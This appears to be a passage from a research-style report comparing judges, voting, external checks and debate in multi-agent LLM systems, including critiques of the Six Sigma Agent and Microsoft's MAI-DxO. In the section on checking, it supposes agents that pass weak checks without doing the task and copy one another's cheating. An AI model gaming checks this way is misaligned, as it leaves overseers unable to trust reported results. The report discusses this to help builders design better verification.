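| The same model judge; system is right 90% of the time | 88.6% | 238 labels |

The limit of two applies only to the last row, where the judge is less reliable than the system. In the second row, the judge is right more often than the system, but it accepts so many wrong answers that it still saves little. The check in the first row saves much more, and a check that uses outside evidence is most likely to match it.

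Dorner and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. On MMLU and a test of chatbot replies, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When a judge gave probabilities instead of simple verdicts, the saving rose, slightly exceeding a factor of two for one other weaker model. The saving can also be larger when judging an answer is much easier than producing it, or when enough data exists to train a specialised judge.

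Using an old model as the judge can make a better replacement look worse. Suppose a builder scores possible replacements on two-option questions by comparing their answers with the current model's. If every replacement is right wherever the current model is right, the best one will score lowest, because each mistake it corrects counts as a disagreement. Dorner and colleagues prove this only for two-option questions. When Llama 3 70B judged ten leading models on four-option questions, the ranking was badly distorted but not fully reversed. Deciding whether to upgrade therefore requires new human labels or an external check.

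The bound applies to estimates of a system's average accuracy. A judge that saves few labels can still save money by helping to select which individual answers a person checks.

### The three methods side by side

In the table, M marks a measurement and R marks reasoning, which includes calculations from published prices. Most entries on set-up and upkeep are based on reasoning.

| | Consensus (majority vote) | External verification | Debate |
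|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost | 6 cents for three 500-token answers (R); stopping early saved 44% of tokens with nine agents (M) | Almost nothing for a script or lookup; at least one model call to read a source (R) | 25 cents for three agents and two rounds (R); 2.2 to 3.4 times the tokens of isolated self-correction (M) |
| Delay | One stage, as long as the slowest agent takes (R) | Under a second for a lookup, but days for an expert (R) | One stage for the first answers and one for each round (R) |
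| Set-up | A common answer format and a rule for ties (R) | Tests, formal statements, source collections or expert time; usually the largest cost (R) | Prompts, a stopping rule and room for the transcript (R) |
| Upkeep | Measure shared errors and reset thresholds after a model change (R) | Update whenever the product, rules or sources change (R) | Repeat the comparison with a vote after a model change (R); if a trained judge decides, retrain it, since judges lost 0.9 to 6.2 points on stronger models' answers (M) |
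| Typical undetected failure | A mistake that all the agents share; 9% of unanimous votes in Kohli's panel were wrong (M) | An error outside what the check covers; 7.8% of repairs that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests were wrong (M) | Agreement on a wrong answer; an average of 90% of Qwen's agents agreed on MMLU-Hard, but only 61% of the final answers were right (M) |

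## What has been shown in working systems?

Companies that build multi-agent systems often report large gains in reliability. To show that a vote, a check or a debate caused the gain, a study has to compare the system with a single agent running the same model on the same budget, and score both against correct answers from outside the system. It also has to test the system with each part removed in turn, because the whole can improve even if one part does nothing.

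Three systems are documented well enough to compare on these points. The Six Sigma Agent, from the company Lyzr, has several models vote on each small step of a business task. Microsoft's MAI-DxO simulates a panel of doctors diagnosing a patient. Anthropic's research product runs several search agents in parallel, and a citation agent then matches the claims to sources.

| System | Single-agent baseline | Matched budget | Outside ground truth | Parts tested separately |
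|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Sigma Agent | Yes, as assumed or rounded error rates | No | None described | In form only, because the results come from a formula |
| MAI-DxO (2025 version) | Yes, but with a much simpler prompt | No | Published diagnoses, compared by a model judge | Budget limits and repeated panels, but not the internal challenge |
| Anthropic's research product | Yes | No | An internal test | No separate result for the citation agent |

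### A claim of 3.4 errors per million

*The Six Sigma Agent* (January 2026) is named after a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million opportunities. The system splits a job, such as checking an invoice against a contract, into small steps. Five agents do each step, a program groups answers with similar meanings, and the system uses the answer from the largest group. If no group is large enough, the system adds agents, up to a total of 13. The paper reports 50,000 errors per million steps for a single GPT-4o-mini agent and 3.4 for the full system, a 14,700-fold improvement.

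Lyzr calculated the figure of 3.4 defects per million rather than counting errors. According to an appendix, the defect rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", which is the same formula that gives the error rate of independent votes. The paper doesn't report how many steps the agents performed or who decided whether the results were right. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one error at that rate, Lyzr would have needed about 880,000 steps with known answers. The paper also gives the same 3.4 for all three kinds of work, although the agents' votes were contested on 8% of steps in financial processing and 14% in contract analysis.

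The formula doesn't give 3.4 errors per million either. With 13 agents that each err 5% of the time, it gives about 1.0. Thirteen is the smallest odd number of agents that meets the 3.4 standard, so the paper seems to have reported its target as its result.

Both figures assume that 13 agents vote on every step, but the system usually stops at five. If it adds agents only after a 3-to-2 split and errors are independent, at least four of the first five agents are wrong on about 30 steps per million. If they give the same wrong answer, the system accepts it. The written rule is looser because it accepts any answer with 60% of the votes, or three out of five. A program that followed it literally would also accept 3-to-2 majorities and could make about 1,160 errors per million steps.

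A larger problem is the assumption that errors are independent, which the paper justifies by giving each call a different random seed and temperature setting. A seed only determines which of its possible answers a model gives on one run. If most of a model's errors are on a few steps that it usually gets wrong, voting will not correct most of them, however many agents take part.

Real models fail in this uneven way. In a project on "five nines" reliability (99.999% accuracy), Eungyeup Kim, Chenchen Gu and colleagues tested models including gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on variations of school mathematics problems, and found that the failures were systematic rather than random. By concentrating their tests on the problems most likely to cause failures, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs to measure a rare error rate.

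The Six Sigma paper does consider correlated errors. It puts the correlation at 0.42 for one model, 0.18 with a varied temperature, and 0.08 for models from different families. (Kohli's panel, drawn from seven families, averaged 0.39 on a harder task.) For a correlation ρ and an individual error rate p, the paper gives

error rate ≤ (1 − ρ) × error rate of independent votes + ρ × p

With ρ at 0.08 and p at 5%, the last term alone allows 4,000 errors per million. That would still be a useful improvement on the 10,000 the paper gives for a single GPT-4o agent, but it is more than a thousand times the claimed rate.

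The paper nevertheless gives about 0.99 as the highest correlation the system can tolerate. This is an algebra mistake, because the paper's formula gives one minus the right answer. With 13 agents, the highest correlation that keeps the bound at 3.4 per million is about 0.00005.

The share of contested votes, about 11%, may be a real measurement, and it doesn't fit the assumptions well. If five agents each erred independently 5% of the time, the right answer would get exactly two or three votes on only 2.3% of steps. Some steps may have had no single right answer. In one example, agents split 3 to 2 on whether a security problem was "critical" or "high", and four more agents made it 6 to 3 for "critical". The extra votes determined the label but didn't show that it was correct. The split also prompted a person to review the case, which was probably more useful than the extra votes.

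MAKER's million-move puzzle is better evidence for voting at every step, because the system ran that many steps and a program could check the result.

### Layers that withhold instead of correcting

In a test of six reliability layers that InfoQ published in November 2026, voting and self-correction withheld doubtful records but didn't recover accuracy. The first stage, which extracted the data, limited how much the whole system could return.

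If an agent in the first stage extracts the right end date from 80 of 100 leases, and every later layer can only withhold answers, the system can return at most 80 right dates, and fewer if a layer rejects some of them. Adding a seventh layer can't raise that limit, but reading the date from a database might raise it to 95. InfoQ therefore recommends replacing generated answers with deterministic lookups where possible, fixing extraction before adding checks, and tracking yield as well as accuracy.

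Voting can correct errors in other kinds of work. Choi and colleagues found that wrong answers to arithmetic problems tend to differ from one another, so the right answer can win. Extraction may be less suited to voting because every agent reads the same text, so a confusing clause is likely to mislead them all in the same way.

A Microsoft prototype also improved when ordinary software took over some of the model's work. *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a system that turned shift logs into summaries for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. Every output was valid JSON, a standard data format, but none met the full specification needed for those uses. The engineers sorted the fields by whether software or the model should fill them in, and rebuilt the process in four passes. Compliance with the specification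 rose from 0% to 100%. That is a large practical gain, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a summary can contain every required section and still describe the wrong fault.

### A panel of doctors played by one model

The evidence for Microsoft's diagnostic system is much better. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version and a test based on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case begins with two or three sentences about a patient. The system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate model holds the full case file and reveals only what the system asks for. If the file lacks a requested test, that model invents a plausible result.

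The published diagnosis is treated as the right answer, and a model judge decides whether the system's wording matches it closely enough. Because o3 was both the judge and the model being tested, it might have favoured its own answers. Doctors checked 112 of its verdicts and disagreed with five, four of which they thought were too strict.

In MAI-DxO, a single model simulates a debate among five specialists. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, another chooses tests, and a third, "Dr. Challenger", looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth controls costs, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. The table shows the results with o3.

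| Configuration | Accuracy | Cost of visits and tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| One panel with a budget limit | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| One panel without a budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels, with a further panel choosing the final diagnosis | 85.5% | $7,184 |

A single panel without a budget limit solved about ten more cases than o3 alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reduction in cost, about 40%, was much clearer. Running several panels solved about 11 more cases, which made the total gain over o3 alone significant. But Nori and colleagues did not run o3 alone several times and choose among those answers, so some of the gain may come from having more attempts. They considered the computing cost, about 15 cents per case, too small to matter, which is reasonable for a hospital but leaves open how much the panel itself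 contributes.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of the internal challenge either. Its variants change the budget, the tests available and the number of panels, but none removes Dr. Challenger. The single agent also received a minimal prompt, while doctors helped design the panel's instructions. A single agent told to list three possible diagnoses and look for contrary evidence might have done just as well.

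Nori and colleagues read through cases in which the panel and o3 disagreed, and they credit both the ranked list and the challenger with keeping the panel from fixing on its first idea. In their main example, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and gave a wrong diagnosis, at a cost of $3,431. The panel's list-keeper raised the possibility of a poison in the hospital, the panel asked the patient about hand sanitiser, and a blood test supported the answer, for $795 in total. This example provides little evidence of the challenger's value, because the list-keeper raised the idea and the patient's answer and the blood test confirmed it.

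The panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies, and weaker models gained more. The gains were significant for every model tested except o3 and o4-mini. The strongest models may have gained less because they already do what the panel's structure makes weaker models do.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a newer study in *Science* on 22 October 2026, in which MAI-DxO was right on 83% of the difficult cases. General physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The first version had drawn objections because it barred doctors from looking anything up and included no routine cases, and the newer tests changed both.

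These results don't show how much the panel contributes. A Chinese report, IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), notes that, according to the study's data, much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, with Microsoft's orchestration adding to it. The best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The comparison with doctors is also limited, because the study included only generalists, while specialists or hospital teams would normally handle the difficult cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a study in a Boston hospital.

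### Who is responsible for checking?

A system can include a checking stage that doesn't work in practice. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 annotated records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks, including AutoGen and ChatDev. Their taxonomy, MAST, sorts the failures into 14 types under three headings: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and failures of verification. Verification failures, which include missing and inadequate checks, made up between a fifth and a quarter of the total.

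That share probably understates how much improved checking could help. When an agent ignores an instruction, that can be classed as a design failure even if a simple test would have caught the resulting error. The share is also of recorded failures, not of all runs, so it doesn't show how often a team's checks fail. *The Six Sigma Agent* quotes another finding from the study, that a single agent using the same model often does better than the team.

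Agents may miss a check because each one leaves it to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when it happens in groups of people. Builders can try to prevent it with little extra work by assigning the check to one named agent. Instead of asking all five agents to review the briefing, the charity's system could make one agent responsible for comparing the lease date with the latest signed amendment. That agent would still need access to the amendment.

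A weak check may also lead agents to copy each other's cheating. If one agent passes the check without doing the task, teammates that see the result accepted might use the same trick. Suppose five agents each cheat independently 2% of the time, and all cheats lead to the same false answer. That answer would win a majority vote about 8 times in 100,000. If copying raised each agent's rate to 40%, it would win 32% of the time. Testing each agent alone could miss this increase because the agents would have no teammates to copy.

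In such a system, a weak check would do more harm than you would expect from its false acceptance rate, because other agents could copy each cheat it accepted. Having all the agents answer before they see one another's work would prevent this copying.

### Products that combine agents and checks

Several commercial products already combine agents with a checking stage, but their makers have published little about how well the checks work. LlamaIndex sells a document-processing product called "deep extraction", which assigns line items, totals and tables to separate agents and then verifies the results. The company recommends simpler extraction for standard forms, or where about 95% accuracy per field is acceptable and people spot-check the rest. Unstract's *LLM Challenge* uses a second model to challenge what the first one extracts from a document. Customers can read the models' exchange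 and the challenger's confidence score, which is itself only a model's estimate.

Walmart runs multi-agent systems every night to forecast inventory for 4,700 stores, according to InfoQ. Its engineers addressed badly formatted outputs and mismatched data by connecting the agents to company data and using agents that repeat a step in a loop. The monthly bill for running the models fell from more than $100,000 to $10,000 when Walmart switched from reserving capacity in advance to paying for what it used. Because the saving came from this billing change, it isn't evidence of how well these fixes worked.

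In 2025, Anthropic reported that a multi-agent team for its research product, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the searchers, scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 working alone on an internal test. This is a relative gain, so if the single agent had scored 40%, the team would have scored 76%. But Anthropic also reported that multi-agent systems typically use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents use about four times as many. On those figures, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. On a separate test of finding hard-to-locate information, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance.

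Splitting the work may still be the best way to use so many tokens, since the search agents can together read more material than would fit in one conversation. The published result doesn't separate that benefit from the effect of the citation agent. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early versions of the search agents tended to choose web pages written to rank highly in search engines over academic papers and other authoritative sources. A citation check can easily miss this problem, because a claim can match a poor source exactly.
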